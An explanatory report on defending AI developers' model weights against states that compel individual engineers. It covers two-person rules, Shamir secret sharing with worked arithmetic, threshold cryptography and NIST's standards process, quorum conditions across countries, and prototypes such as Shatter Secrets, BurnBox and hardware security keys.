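# Multi-party authorization and split key custody against the compulsion of individual engineers

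## What a state can demand from one engineer

Multi-party authorization requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. If it requires exactly two, it is called a two-person rule. Split key custody applies the same idea to cryptography. Several people each hold one piece of a key, called a key share, and the key can't be used unless a set number of shares are combined. Both are common protections against theft and error. AI developers have a further reason to want them, because a government that wants a developer's most valuable file may try to get it through one employee.

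Suppose an engineer has access to the weights of her company's best model, the file that holds everything the model has learned. She flies to another country to visit her parents. At the airport, two officers take her into a side room, ask about her job, and then ask for the weights. They may have a court order, or they may threaten to detain her or harm her parents. This is compulsion, meaning a state's use of legal orders, detention or threats to pressure a person to act or disclose information. Her own government could do the same at home.

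The scene is hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though such a count might miss a handover under a secret order. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, gives real examples of the methods in the scene. US border officers detained an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on his return from Chile and pressed him to let them search his NASA-issued phone. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

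States have also begun to single out individual AI staff. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times in May 2026, says that Chinese agencies now require some AI researchers, founders and executives at private firms to get approval before traveling abroad, and that they choose people by their importance to the country rather than by seniority or employer. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The exit bans that China introduced on September 15 for citizens who endanger its industrial or technological security are better established; AFP covered them in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel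 curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These measures are meant to keep know-how in the country, so they are not evidence that anyone has demanded weights from an engineer. They do show that the government keeps lists of individual AI workers and is willing to involve their families. The government can also more easily compel a person who cannot leave the country.

### Why one copy is enough

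Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. For leading models, they fill terabytes and are expensive to produce. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. RAND also puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A thief who takes the full file of weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

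Once a copy of the model leaves the developer's machines, the developer has no control over whoever holds it. It can refuse a customer's request, watch for abuse and close an account only while the model runs on machines it controls, and it cannot recall a copy. The number of copies that remain safe therefore hardly matters after one has been lost.

The attacker may not need a complete copy. RAND points out that a model still performs decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

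The developer cannot keep the weights locked away, because it needs them for training, research, internal use and serving customers. Sometimes another organization also runs the model on its own premises. Researchers may copy the weights to a separate server for convenience, and that copy may go untracked. Somebody's approval, device or password gives access to each copy, and the officers only need the engineer to have such access to one of them.

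### Four kinds of demand

A state could demand an act, an object, a secret or some knowledge from an engineer, and a defense that works well against one of these demands can be worthless against another.

An act is something the engineer does with the access she already has, such as copying a file to a given address, approving a pending request, or changing a line in the code that protects the weights. The officers need her at a keyboard, but they don't need to understand the system themselves.

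The objects a state can demand from an engineer are her laptop, her phone and the small plug-in security key she logs in with. It may not need her cooperation to get them. RAND notes that states often gain access to devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection, and that capable actors can reach devices left in hotel rooms. Encrypting the drive helps, but a hidden camera in the room can record the password as she types it.

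A secret is a password, a PIN or a key share. Secrets are dangerous because they are small. A 256-bit encryption key that protects a terabyte of weights is 32 bytes long, so the engineer could write it on a slip of paper. If the state has already stolen the encrypted file by hacking, demanding the whole key amounts to demanding the weights.

A state can demand that an engineer tell it what she knows, such as where copies of the model are stored, who else can approve a request, and how her team trained the model. Some of this knowledge consists of what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) calls algorithmic insights, which are techniques or pieces of design know-how that materially improve AI systems. She can easily remember an idea that improved the model and pass it on in conversation, whereas nobody could memorize a terabyte of model weights.

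In practice the officers would combine these demands. The laptop is little use without the password, and the password may only lead to a screen that requires a colleague's approval. The most useful thing she has is then her knowledge of who that colleague is and where he is this week.

### The compelled engineer and the willing insider

Security teams call a threat from someone with legitimate access an insider threat, and they mostly picture someone who wants money or wants to do harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists typical motives: personal grievance, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage on behalf of a foreign adversary. An engineer compelled by a state has none of these motives and may be loyal to her employer. The state may be watching her and may have ordered her not to warn her employer, and she may be unable to refuse because the state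 would punish her parents.

Much of the standard defense against insiders assumes that they act by choice, so it is less effective when a state coerces them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends enhanced background checks for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, partly to counter foreign recruitment of staff. RAND proposes repeating extensive screening every six months for people with access to model weights. Such checks can reveal debts, hidden loyalties and perhaps relatives in a country that might use them as leverage, but they cannot predict which honest employee an officer will stop at passport control.

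Deterrence is a weaker defense. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors their dealings with the weights and will prosecute tampering aggressively. This gives a disgruntled employee good reason to reconsider, but a prison term at home years later is a weak threat to someone who is already in a cell. Good pay makes bribes less tempting but does nothing about a threat to an engineer's family.

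Colleagues may have little time to notice that an engineer is being compelled. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of convicted employees who had taken material out. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior or changes in behavior before the arrest. A grievance takes months to grow and tends to show, but compulsion can begin and end within hours. RAND also advises staff to report any suspicious approach, which works only if they are free to do so.

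The two kinds of insider overlap, because an adversary often turns a willing insider into a compelled one. He persuades someone to do a small favor, such as copying one harmless file, then tells her that it was a serious offense and threatens to report her. Vetting, training and decent pay still help prevent that first favor, so developers should keep them.

RAND asked experts to score how likely different methods of attack were to succeed, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker. Extortion got a 5, meaning more than an 80 percent chance of success, for the most capable state operations, and a 4, meaning 60 to 80 percent, for the two classes below. Bribery got identical scores. The scores are for an ordinary technology company with basic security, and any real step toward the weights counts as a success. They also round off opinions that varied a lot on human intelligence operations. They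 are therefore little evidence of whether one frightened engineer could deliver a model from a well-defended company.

RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that a developer whose own government uses its powers on home soil will have a significantly harder time. RAND's most direct remedy for extortion is bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, but guards who might stop a kidnapper cannot turn away the local police.

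### Designs that take the choice away from her

If persuasion and punishment cannot do the job, what remains is to arrange things so that her giving in achieves little.

Multi-party authorization is the basic defense when a state demands that an engineer do something, such as copy the weights. She can file the request, but it cannot proceed until someone else approves it, ideally someone in another country who would question it. State officers may get around this by telling her to declare an emergency and use emergency access, a procedure that bypasses normal approvals when systems or people are unavailable. Multi-party authorization can also fail if the state issues a company-level order, a demand addressed to the developer itself. The developer can then direct all its staff, so the engineer and the approver receive the same instruction from their employer.

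A second defense against acts is confidential computing, which limits what the machines can be used to do. It relies on attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a chip about which hardware and software are running on it. A developer can set up its systems so that the weights decrypt only inside a protected area of a chip whose attestation shows that it is running approved code, and that code answers queries but has no function for exporting the weights. A state then can't force an engineer who administers the machine to type a copy command, because there isn't one. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all priorities for AI security. In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) listed it among several measures that were not yet widely used but that developers could put in place within a year.

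The defense against demands for objects is a clean travel device, a laptop or phone that carries no sensitive data and no standing access while its user is abroad. Officers can copy everything on it without obtaining anything sensitive. This works only if the user cannot restore her usual access while officers are holding her, since otherwise they can demand that act instead of the device.

A hardware-bound credential is a login key that cannot be copied out of the physical device that holds it, so an engineer who uses one has no login key in her memory to reveal. She still has the device, and probably a PIN for it, so this is an improvement over a memorized key if she has left the device at home.

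The developer can go further by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among, say, five people in five countries so that any three can use it. The number of share holders or approvers who must act together is called a quorum, and a quorum of k out of n is written k-of-n. The engineer's share is useless to the officers on its own, and the mathematical reasons for this are quite strong. Threshold cryptography also lets the holders jointly decrypt or sign without assembling the key on one computer, which would briefly hold all of it.

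The protection such a scheme gives depends on how many share holders one state can compel at a given moment, including visitors. That number changes as holders travel. If a company spreads five shares over five countries, requires three for a quorum, and flies three of the holders to the same conference, it has a quorum in one jurisdiction for those few days.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to protect. The only real tool is compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their work needs, so that an engineer cannot reveal what she never learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights. But a research engineer needs to know a good deal to do her work, and no approval rule can make her forget it.

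### Impossible, detectable or pointless

Developers can have three aims for these designs. The most ambitious is to make it impossible for an engineer to release the weights, even if she cooperates fully and sincerely. A more modest aim is to make release detectable, so that she can start the process but others will see it. The third is to remove the reason to pressure her at all.

Detection is of little use unless it happens before the file leaves. RAND, for instance, suggests waiting at least 24 hours before adopting a proposed change to the code that guards the weights, so that several people have time to notice and block it. If an alarm goes off after the file has left, the company learns what it has lost. The alarm may also put the engineer in more danger if her captors conclude that she set it off on purpose.

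Removing the reason for pressure is the aim that matters most to the engineer personally, and meeting the other two aims does not guarantee it. The officers have to be told, and believe, that she cannot do what they demand. If they don't believe it, they will think she is being stubborn when she truthfully says she can't help, however sound the design is. This is a reason to publicize the safeguards. Yet RAND advises developers facing the more capable attackers to treat details of their weight security as sensitive, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that evidence on insider defenses go mainly to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit it. A developer could probably publish the rule that no one person can release the weights, and say who has checked it, while hiding the details. An interrogator might not be convinced by this, and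 if he is, he may move on to her colleagues or serve an order on the company.

Evaluating any of these designs therefore requires evidence of whether it still works when one engineer hands over every device and password and does whatever the officers tell her. It also requires evidence of what she can still give away if the design does work. A two-person rule might prevent her from copying the weights, but she could still name the colleague who could have approved the copy, and he may land at the same airport the next week, where the officers could compel him too.

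## What secret sharing proves about key shares held in several countries

The engineer in the side room can name a colleague, and the officers may be able to catch that colleague too. Whether this gets them the weights depends on how many colleagues they need. A developer that encrypts its weights and divides the key can choose that number by using secret sharing, a method that is almost fifty years old.

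*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, proposed a scheme that uses a curve instead of padlocks.

### Shamir's scheme with small numbers

Two points fix a straight line, and three points fix a parabola. In general, it takes k points to fix a polynomial whose highest power of x is k − 1. In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the curve's height at x = 0, and each holder gets the curve's height at a different x.

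Suppose the secret is 11 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, meaning the person or machine that makes the shares, proceeds like this:

1. Pick a prime number bigger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 19. From now on all arithmetic is modulo 19: divide by 19 and keep only the remainder.
2. Pick two random numbers from 0 to 18, say 8 and 7, and write down f(x) = 11 + 8x + 7x².
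3. Give holder 1 the value f(1), holder 2 the value f(2), and so on up to holder 5.
4. Destroy the formula and the dealer's copy of the secret.

f(1) is 26, which leaves 7 after division by 19. The five shares come out as 7, 17, 3, 3 and 17. The repeated values do no harm, because a share is a value together with its holder's number.

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by interpolation, the standard way of finding a curve from points on it. For any polynomial of this degree, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), because the x and x² terms cancel on the right-hand side. With the three shares this gives 21 − 51 + 3 = −27, and adding 19 twice gives 11. Any other three holders get the same answer using different multipliers.

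Now suppose the officers have only the shares of holders 1 and 2, which are 7 and 17. They can try out every possible secret, but every one of them fits:

| If the secret were | the formula would be | and holder 3's share would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15x + 11x² | 11 |
| 5 | 5 + 17x + 4x² | 16 |
| 11 | 11 + 8x + 7x² | 3 |
| 12 | 12 + 16x + 17x² | 4 |

All four formulas give 7 at x = 1 and 17 at x = 2. Each of the other fifteen candidates also has exactly one formula that gives these values, and since the dealer picked the coefficients at random, all nineteen candidates are equally likely. After compelling two people, the officers have the same one-in-nineteen chance of guessing the secret as they had before.

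Shamir's proof extends this argument to any k and any suitable prime. Unlike most cryptography, it doesn't assume that some problem is hard to compute, so a state gains nothing from having better computers. It does need truly random coefficients and modular arithmetic. In ordinary whole numbers, holder 1's share would be 26, and she would know that the secret is at most 26.

A real key has 256 bits, so the dealer uses a much larger prime or cuts the key into blocks. Each share is no longer than the key.

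### Old shares and false shares

A state could compel three holders over three years, one each year. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new shares. If the dealer adds 4x + 9x² to the formula above, the secret stays 11 and the shares become 1, 4, 1, 11 and 15. Officers who combine the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 get 9, and they cannot tell from the number that it is wrong.

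Refreshing also helps when a holder disappears. Her four colleagues can move to a new set of shares without her, and if she later gives up her old share, it can't be combined with their new ones. They have to delete their own old shares, because any three old shares still produce the key. They also have to notice that she is missing before the officers reach two more holders.

Plain secret sharing doesn't protect against a holder who submits a false share. If holder 3 hands in 4 instead of 3, the result is 12 and nobody can tell who caused it. Verifiable secret sharing, which dates from the 1980s, fixes this. The dealer also publishes scrambled versions of the coefficients, which let a holder check a share without learning the secret. This check exposes a dishonest dealer as well as a dishonest holder.

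Verifiability lets officers immediately test a share that they compel an engineer to hand over. Without it, a frightened engineer could invent a number, and the officers would not find out until they had two more shares. But verifiability also lets her prove that she has given up the only share she has, which might protect her better than being able to lie.

### Where the key comes together

Some methods of requiring three people for a decryption still let one of them bypass the other two.

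The simplest arrangement is an approval rule enforced by software. The whole key sits on a server, and a program releases it once three people have approved. This doesn't use Shamir's mathematics. An administrator who can edit the program, add names to the list of approvers or read the server's memory can get the key without anyone's approval, so officers need to compel only that administrator.

Secret sharing keeps the whole key out of storage, but the shares must be combined to use it. Shamir's example is a company that signs its checks electronically. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing device takes any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it. Shamir points out that the device holds no secret and so needs no protection against inspection, but this is true only between signings. During a signing the device holds the entire key,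 and anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy. Refreshing the shares afterwards won't help, because the new shares reconstruct the same key. So if a developer protects its weights this way, officers who want them need only compel whoever maintains the machine that combines the shares, then wait for the next legitimate decryption.

Threshold cryptography avoids that moment. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite the public to submit designs for it. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

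The toy numbers show how holders can use a key without anyone assembling it. Suppose that decrypting a file takes the product 11 × V, where V is a public number attached to the file. Holder 1 sends 7V, holder 2 sends 17V and holder 3 sends 3V. Anyone can combine these with the same multipliers as before, working modulo 19: 3 × 7V − 3 × 17V + 3V = 11V. Nobody has sent a share or computed 11. With ordinary numbers, however, anyone could divide by V to find the shares and the key. Many real schemes therefore make V a point on an elliptic curve. Computers can easily multiply such a point by a number, but nobody has a practical way to undo the multiplication with today's machines.

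Shamir's proof holds against unlimited computing power, but a threshold scheme of this kind fails if someone learns to undo that multiplication, which a large quantum computer could do. According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable standards for signatures and public-key encryption by 2035.

In February 2026, the blogger jeremylem built a small working 2-of-3 scheme that costs about $15 a month, with one share on a server in Paris, one in Geneva and a third planned as a standby in Frankfurt. When Amazon's cloud service wants to encrypt or decrypt something, the Paris machine computes its part, fetches the other part from Geneva and combines them. The divided key never exists whole on any machine, but combining the parts produces an ordinary encryption key, which stays in the Paris machine's memory while it handles the request. Because the same key name always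 produces the same encryption key, whoever controls the Paris machine can copy that key once and then use it without contacting Geneva. This undercuts the blogger's claim that any large-scale decryption would show up in Geneva's logs.

The scheme has a more basic weakness as a defense against compulsion, because the Geneva server answers every request with the right certificate without knowing what the request is for. The mathematics guarantees that two shares take part in each decryption, but not that two people have agreed to it or know what they are agreeing to. Thieves have exploited this gap to empty quorum-protected cryptocurrency wallets. The blogger suggests that Geneva could watch for a sudden flood of requests, which is sensible for a store of many small files but less useful for a model, where one request may unlock everything.

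### The state of the standards

NIST has not yet standardized threshold cryptography. The five publications of its own that it lists on the subject, from 2019 to 2026, are reports, a roadmap, a bulletin and the call for submissions. Brandão's slides for the opening workshop, *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (2026), state that the process is not a competition to select a standard. NIST is collecting designs, code and measurements for public study and plans to publish a report in about 2027.

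NIST originally set October 19, 2026 as the deadline for complete packages. It has since received 26, 10 and 24 preliminary proposals in three rounds, and has postponed confirming the deadlines until after the third round's talks, which end on October 13. Of the 23 teams in the first round, 15 proposed ways to divide digital signatures. Those could be useful for approving code, but a developer that wants to divide the key to its weights needs divided decryption. The category for NIST's own public-key encryption methods received its first two proposals only in the third round.

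A developer can split its keys now, because Shamir's scheme is simple and threshold software exists. But it has to choose a design without side-by-side comparisons by outsiders.

The call requires submitters to prove that their scheme is safe when some participants cheat, but the proof may assume that the attacker chose those participants before the protocol began. That assumption doesn't fit a state that detains key holders as they happen to enter the country, because it chooses its targets as it goes. Brandão and Peralta would prefer a proof against such an adaptive attacker but accept a reasoned argument, because the proofs are hard. In the classic example they give of what can go wrong, a protocol hands all its powers to a small group that nobody could guess in advance, then announces who is in it, which tells an adaptive attacker whom to target.

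### How many countries

A developer that copies its weights to data centers in five countries gives five states a chance to obtain the whole file. Dividing a key among countries has the opposite effect. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026), a law paper on cross-border data transfers, draws this contrast for systems with each node in a different country, where compromising one node is not enough to recover the key as long as the threshold is at least two. But a state may be able to reach more than one node, or more than one person, so a developer has to count how many shares each state could obtain.

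Let n be the number of holders with one share each, k the quorum, and r the number of reachable holders, those whom one state can compel at a given moment. Assume that everyone it reaches gives in. The state then cannot release the key as long as

r ≤ k − 1.

It might also want to stop the developer from using its own model. It can do this by holding so many people that the others fall short of a quorum. The others number n − r, so the state cannot block use as long as

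n − r ≥ k.

For a 3-of-5 scheme, both conditions require r ≤ 2. Shamir recommended this balance, with n = 2k − 1. Other choices favor either secrecy or availability. A 5-of-7 scheme keeps the key safe from a state that can reach four holders, but a state that can reach three can lock the developer out. Many developers would accept that risk because nobody can recall a leaked model. They would then be tempted to keep a spare copy of the weights somewhere more convenient, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

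These counts also assume the best case. Brandão and Peralta accept schemes in which one misbehaving participant can abort a run, provided the key stays secret. After an abort, the developer has to work out who caused it and try again without that person. Some threshold schemes tolerate fewer than k − 1 corrupt holders, and for those schemes the lower number replaces k − 1 in the first condition.

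If any t states might cooperate, the developer needs holders in at least 2t + 1 countries to ensure that those states can neither release the key nor block its use. Suppose the holders live in only 2t countries, divided into two groups of t. If the first group cannot block use, the second group must have at least k holders, which is enough to release the key.

If every country has the same number of holders, 2t + 1 countries are also enough. With h holders in each of m countries, any t states reach th holders, so k must be at least th + 1. The remaining (m − t)h holders must number at least k. Such a k exists exactly when (m − 2t)h ≥ 1, which means m ≥ 2t + 1. Resisting any one, two or three states acting together therefore takes at least three, five or seven countries, respectively.

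### What a trip does

A 3-of-5 scheme with two holders in country A, two in B and one in C meets both conditions against any single state while every holder is at home. If one of the holders from B or C travels to A, the scheme no longer meets them against A, because three holders are then in that country.

| Who travels | Reachable in A | Reachable in B | Reachable in C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
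| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 1 | Both conditions hold |
| C's holder visits A | 3 | 2 | 0 | A can release the key or block its use |
| One of A's holders visits B | 1 | 3 | 1 | B can release the key or block its use |
| One of A's holders visits C | 1 | 2 | 2 | Both conditions hold |

If the five holders live in five different countries, one holder's trip to another's country puts two holders within that state's reach, which is still safe. A second visitor to the same country makes three, which is a quorum. Two allied governments that cooperate, with one resident holder each, already have two between them, so a single business trip to either country by another holder completes the quorum and removes both protections.

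A government that can threaten a traveler's parents still has a hold on her after she leaves. The table assumes that this hold ends when she leaves, so it can understate her home country's power to compel her. For planning purposes, she may count as being in both countries.

A developer could instead keep the share from traveling. If it sits in a device in her office that she can't operate from abroad, the host country can't get the share by compelling her. Her home country can still seize the device.

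It could also change what counts as a quorum. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (Schillinger and Schindelhauer, 2019) extends Shamir's scheme to compartments, groups that each run their own sharing scheme. For example, three countries could have three holders each, where any two holders can supply their country's part and any two countries' parts give the key. If one holder from B and one from C visit A, A's government can reach five people, who would be a quorum in a plain 5-of-9 scheme, but it still has only A's part. Compartments also add a weakness, because if two holders from each of two countries visit a fourth country, those four people are enough to give its government the key.

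Schillinger and Schindelhauer also describe crucial shares, which every recovery requires. Keeping a crucial share in a country the developer trusts would stop all other states from releasing the key without that share. But that country could then shut the developer out at any time by withholding it.

The threshold is a number of shares, not people. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three shares so that she can sign checks alone. If she holds three shares in a 3-of-5 scheme, a country she travels to could obtain the key by compelling only her.

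### The odds that three people give in

Suppose each of five holders yields to a state with probability 0.1. If they yield independently, exactly three yield with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, exactly four with probability 0.00045, and all five with probability 0.00001. The probability that at least three yield is then 0.00856, or about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent if one person holds the whole key.

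The 0.1 is invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.3, the chance of losing the key is about 16 percent. At 0.5 it is 50 percent, so dividing the key gains nothing, and above that a 3-of-5 scheme does worse than a single holder. RAND's experts put the chance that extortion by the most capable states succeeds above 80 percent, though they used a looser definition of success. At 80 percent per holder, a state gets three shares about 94 percent of the time, so dividing a key is close to useless if the state can reach every holder. The protection comes from the holders it can't reach, and it is safer to assume that all the others will give in.

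The other weak assumption is that the holders yield independently. All five probably work for the same company, and an order to that company could reach them all at once through their employer. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an event that makes all five yield together, and that otherwise each yields independently with a probability of about 5.3 percent. Each holder's overall chance of yielding is still 10 percent, so assessing the holders one at a time would not reveal the added risk. But the chance that the state gets three shares rises about sixfold, from 0.9 to 5.1 percent.

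The Paris and Geneva prototype has this flaw. Its builder argues that there is no single point of legal compulsion, because a French court order yields one share and a Swiss order another. But the same person appears to have set up both machines and to control them, so an order to that person would cover both shares.

Shared suppliers have a similar effect. In *Shamir's secret sharing*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Stanley (2019) replies to Henry Baker, who had long recommended keeping shares in several countries as a defense against warrants, extradition and "rubber hose" attacks (beating the secret out of someone). Baker was surprised that nobody seemed to do this, and guessed that too few countries had cloud providers other than Amazon and Microsoft. Stanley agreed that the big providers have financial reasons to concentrate their operations, and recommended spreading shares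 across independent companies as well as countries. This is practitioners' opinion from seven years ago, but the logic holds, because an American company that owns data centers in five countries is still subject to American courts.

Alliances also reduce the number of countries that are effectively independent. If three of the five countries act on each other's requests, together they can obtain three of the five shares, and the scheme fails as if all three holders lived in one country. By the 2t + 1 rule, the developer would need seven countries and a 4-of-7 quorum. It would also have to guess correctly which governments will still be on good terms when the request comes.

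### Running weights and stray copies

Splitting a key protects a model's weights only while they are encrypted. To run the model, servers must decrypt the weights and load them into memory, and anyone who can read that memory doesn't need a key share. The prototype's builder concedes the same point about Amazon, which handles the customer's data unencrypted whenever it delivers a file and could be compelled by a government to keep a copy. A popular model stays decrypted on many servers around the clock, so an engineer who administers those servers is probably a better target than any share holder. Attested hardware can reduce this exposure, but its security depends on the chips.

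In principle, a developer could keep the weights encrypted even while they are in use, through fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. NIST's call also invites designs for this. Brandão and Peralta work through the use case of encrypting data with a standard cipher, which is a tiny computation compared with running a large language model.

The protection also depends on how often the developer needs the key. Secret sharing gives its full protection when the key is for a backup or a retired model that nobody plans to run, because three people in three countries can call each other, ask why the key is needed and take a day to decide. Servers in daily use restart at all hours, and no company will wake three people on different continents each time. It will have machines release the shares automatically instead, and then it has the Geneva problem, because those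 machines approve any request with the right certificate.

The key may also exist outside the scheme. The dealer knew it when making the shares, and a dealer who kept the formula can compute the key and every share. Distributed key generation, another category in the NIST call, removes this risk by having the holders create their shares jointly, so no dealer ever has the key. Ordinary training can't create the weights this way, because it writes them in memory unencrypted. The proof doesn't cover any copy that someone made before encryption or after a decryption. An engineer without a share who remembers which server still has last month's test copy could be more useful to the officers than two shareholders.

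## Experiments with travel devices, security keys and split models

Splitting the key to a model's weights doesn't protect the engineer's laptop, her login or a model that is already running. Researchers have built prototypes to protect each of these. Most of the prototypes apply the idea behind key shares to the engineer, who gives up something before she travels so that she can't do what the officers want even if she tries.

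### Locking herself out before the border

Atwater and Goldberg (2018), in *Shatter Secrets*, propose that a traveler share her laptop's encryption key among friends at her destination. They wrote an Android app that does this with Shamir's scheme. She carries the locked laptop and a phone with the app, which works like this:

1. The phone generates a new key, K, and keeps it.
2. It splits the laptop's key into, say, three shares, any two of which are enough, and encrypts each share with K.
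3. It sends one encrypted share to each of three friends, then erases the laptop's key and all the shares.
4. Once she has crossed the border, she visits two of the friends and taps her phone against theirs. Her phone collects their shares over NFC, the short-range radio behind contactless payments, and rebuilds the laptop's key.

The friends can't recover the key without her, because they don't have K. Officers who secretly copy both of her devices at the airport still need the shares on two friends' phones. The app transfers shares only by touch, because officers could otherwise call the friends and impersonate her, or make her call them.

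Atwater and Goldberg designed this for border searches. They assume the officers let the traveler continue, and they hope her friends' rights as citizens would protect them from a search. An engineer can't count on either if the state wants her company's model. Her friends live at the destination, so the government that is questioning her can reach all of them, and she knows their names. The officers could also wait until she has unlocked the laptop and stop her again on her way out. She could give the shares to colleagues at home instead, but then the laptop would stay locked for the whole trip and she would have no reason to bring it.

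*BurnBox* (Tyagi, Mughees and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that lets a user temporarily lock herself out of particular files and keep access to the rest. The program encrypts each file with its own key, stores the encrypted file in the cloud and keeps the key on her laptop. To revoke her access to a file, it erases that key. A backup of the key stays on the laptop, but it can only be decrypted with a separate restoration key, which she has left at home or with a friend. If she deletes a file permanently, the laptop keeps a similar record, so someone who searches it can't tell deleted files from revoked ones.

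In this design, the opponent has every version of every encrypted file the user ever uploaded, can copy her laptop and can make her give up all her passwords. Deleting files from the cloud might not stop him, since providers don't always erase them. Dropbox once kept deleted files for eight years by accident. But Tyagi and colleagues also assume that he finds the laptop switched off, leaves no malware on it and can't make her fetch the restoration key.

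That last assumption is the weakest for an engineer. If her husband has the restoration key and would send it if she called in distress, the officers can get it too. Her employer could keep it in a safe in a country she isn't visiting and release it only to her in person.

BurnBox revokes a file in less than 0.03 seconds, even with about 10,000 files stored, so a few minutes' warning is enough. Its index for 100,000 files is less than 80 megabytes. Jaeger and Tyagi (2020), in *Handling Adaptive Compromise for Practical Encryption Schemes*, later gave new security proofs for BurnBox against an opponent who chooses which keys to compromise during the attack. The proofs cover only the cryptography. The operating system can still reveal a revoked file through a list of recent documents, a search index or a saved screenshot, and a burst of disk activity just before landing may look suspicious.

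Neither tool requires the traveler to lie, unlike deniable encryption, an older approach in which she unlocks decoy files and pretends that there is nothing else. The decoys and her acting must be convincing, and the lie could get her into legal trouble. The law on compelled decryption matters for the design of such tools in general, and Scheffler and Varia (2021) hope to influence both the law and the design with *Protecting Cryptography Against Compelled Self-Incrimination*.

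### A password she cannot say

In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues tried to create a password that a user could hold in her head and use but couldn't tell anyone, much as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

The user learns a sequence of 30 keystrokes by playing a computer game. Circles fall down six columns, and she presses the matching key as each circle reaches the bottom. The game adjusts its speed so that she gets about 70 percent right. The sequence keeps recurring among random keystrokes, and after 3,780 circles, which take 30 to 45 minutes, she plays it better than other sequences, usually without recognizing it. To log in, she plays for another five or six minutes, and the system checks whether she does better on her sequence than on two random ones. There are more than 240 billion possible sequences.

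The journal version of *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* reports that 35 people, tested right after training, got an average of 79.2 percent of the keystrokes right in their trained sequence and 70.6 percent in the others. But a login system has to recognize individuals, and the difference was statistically reliable for only 25 of the 35. It was reliable for 15 of the 32 people who came back after a week, and for 49 of the 80 who came back after two weeks and took a test twice as long. A login system that locked out 40 or 50 percent of staff after a week or two away would be impractical for a company.

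The secret was fairly well hidden, though. Participants found their own sequence only slightly more familiar than new ones, rating it 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.15. The researchers also tried and failed to extract the sequence by measuring how well people played every possible three-key fragment. In a cruder attack, a stranger deliberately plays badly on two of the three sequences and has a one-in-three chance of getting in. The researchers propose training each user on four sequences and mixing them with eight random ones, so that a stranger would have a 1 in 495 chance of guessing the right four.

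The main problem for a traveling engineer is that the officers don't need to learn the password, because they can put her in front of a laptop, have her play the game and then take over the session. Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge this and say the system must require physical presence. Such a system might protect the door of a data center at home, where a guard can see who is playing. Satish, Rajesh and colleagues have since proposed NeuroCrypt, which adds sound and touch to the training game, but the officers can still make a better-trained user log in for them.

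None of these studies put anyone under real pressure from a state. The game's players were paid volunteers recruited online, Atwater and Goldberg report no user tests, and Tyagi and colleagues measured only speed and storage. Open Privacy says on its *Shatter Secrets* page that it wants to do user research with journalists and activists in Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, which would at least involve people who face such searches. Researchers can't ethically detain and threaten participants, so they can show that a traveler lacks a key but not how officers react when she tells them. Atwater and Goldberg want the software to make it very clear that she can't unlock the device. An officer who believes this may let her go, or he may hold her until someone sends the missing piece.

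### What a security key proves

Many companies have replaced or supplemented passwords with hardware-bound credentials, usually in the form of a small plug-in token. The engineer first registers her token:

1. She plugs it in and touches it. A chip inside generates two matching keys, a private key that stays in the chip and a public key that goes to her employer's login server.
2. The token can also send a device attestation, a signature made with a key that the manufacturer built in. From this, the server can tell that the new key sits in an approved model of token and not in a program that imitates one.

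When she logs in later, the server sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. Her browser adds the address of the website she is on. She types her PIN, which unlocks the token but never reaches the server, and touches the token. The chip signs the challenge and the address with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can log in by reusing an old signature.

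Security keys work very well against phishing, where a criminal lures someone to a fake login page. The criminal can pass on the real server's challenge, but the browser reports the fake page's address, so he can't get a signature that the real server would accept. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that phishers had not taken over any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Google was counting its own incidents and had no comparison group, but the way the keys work makes the claim believable.

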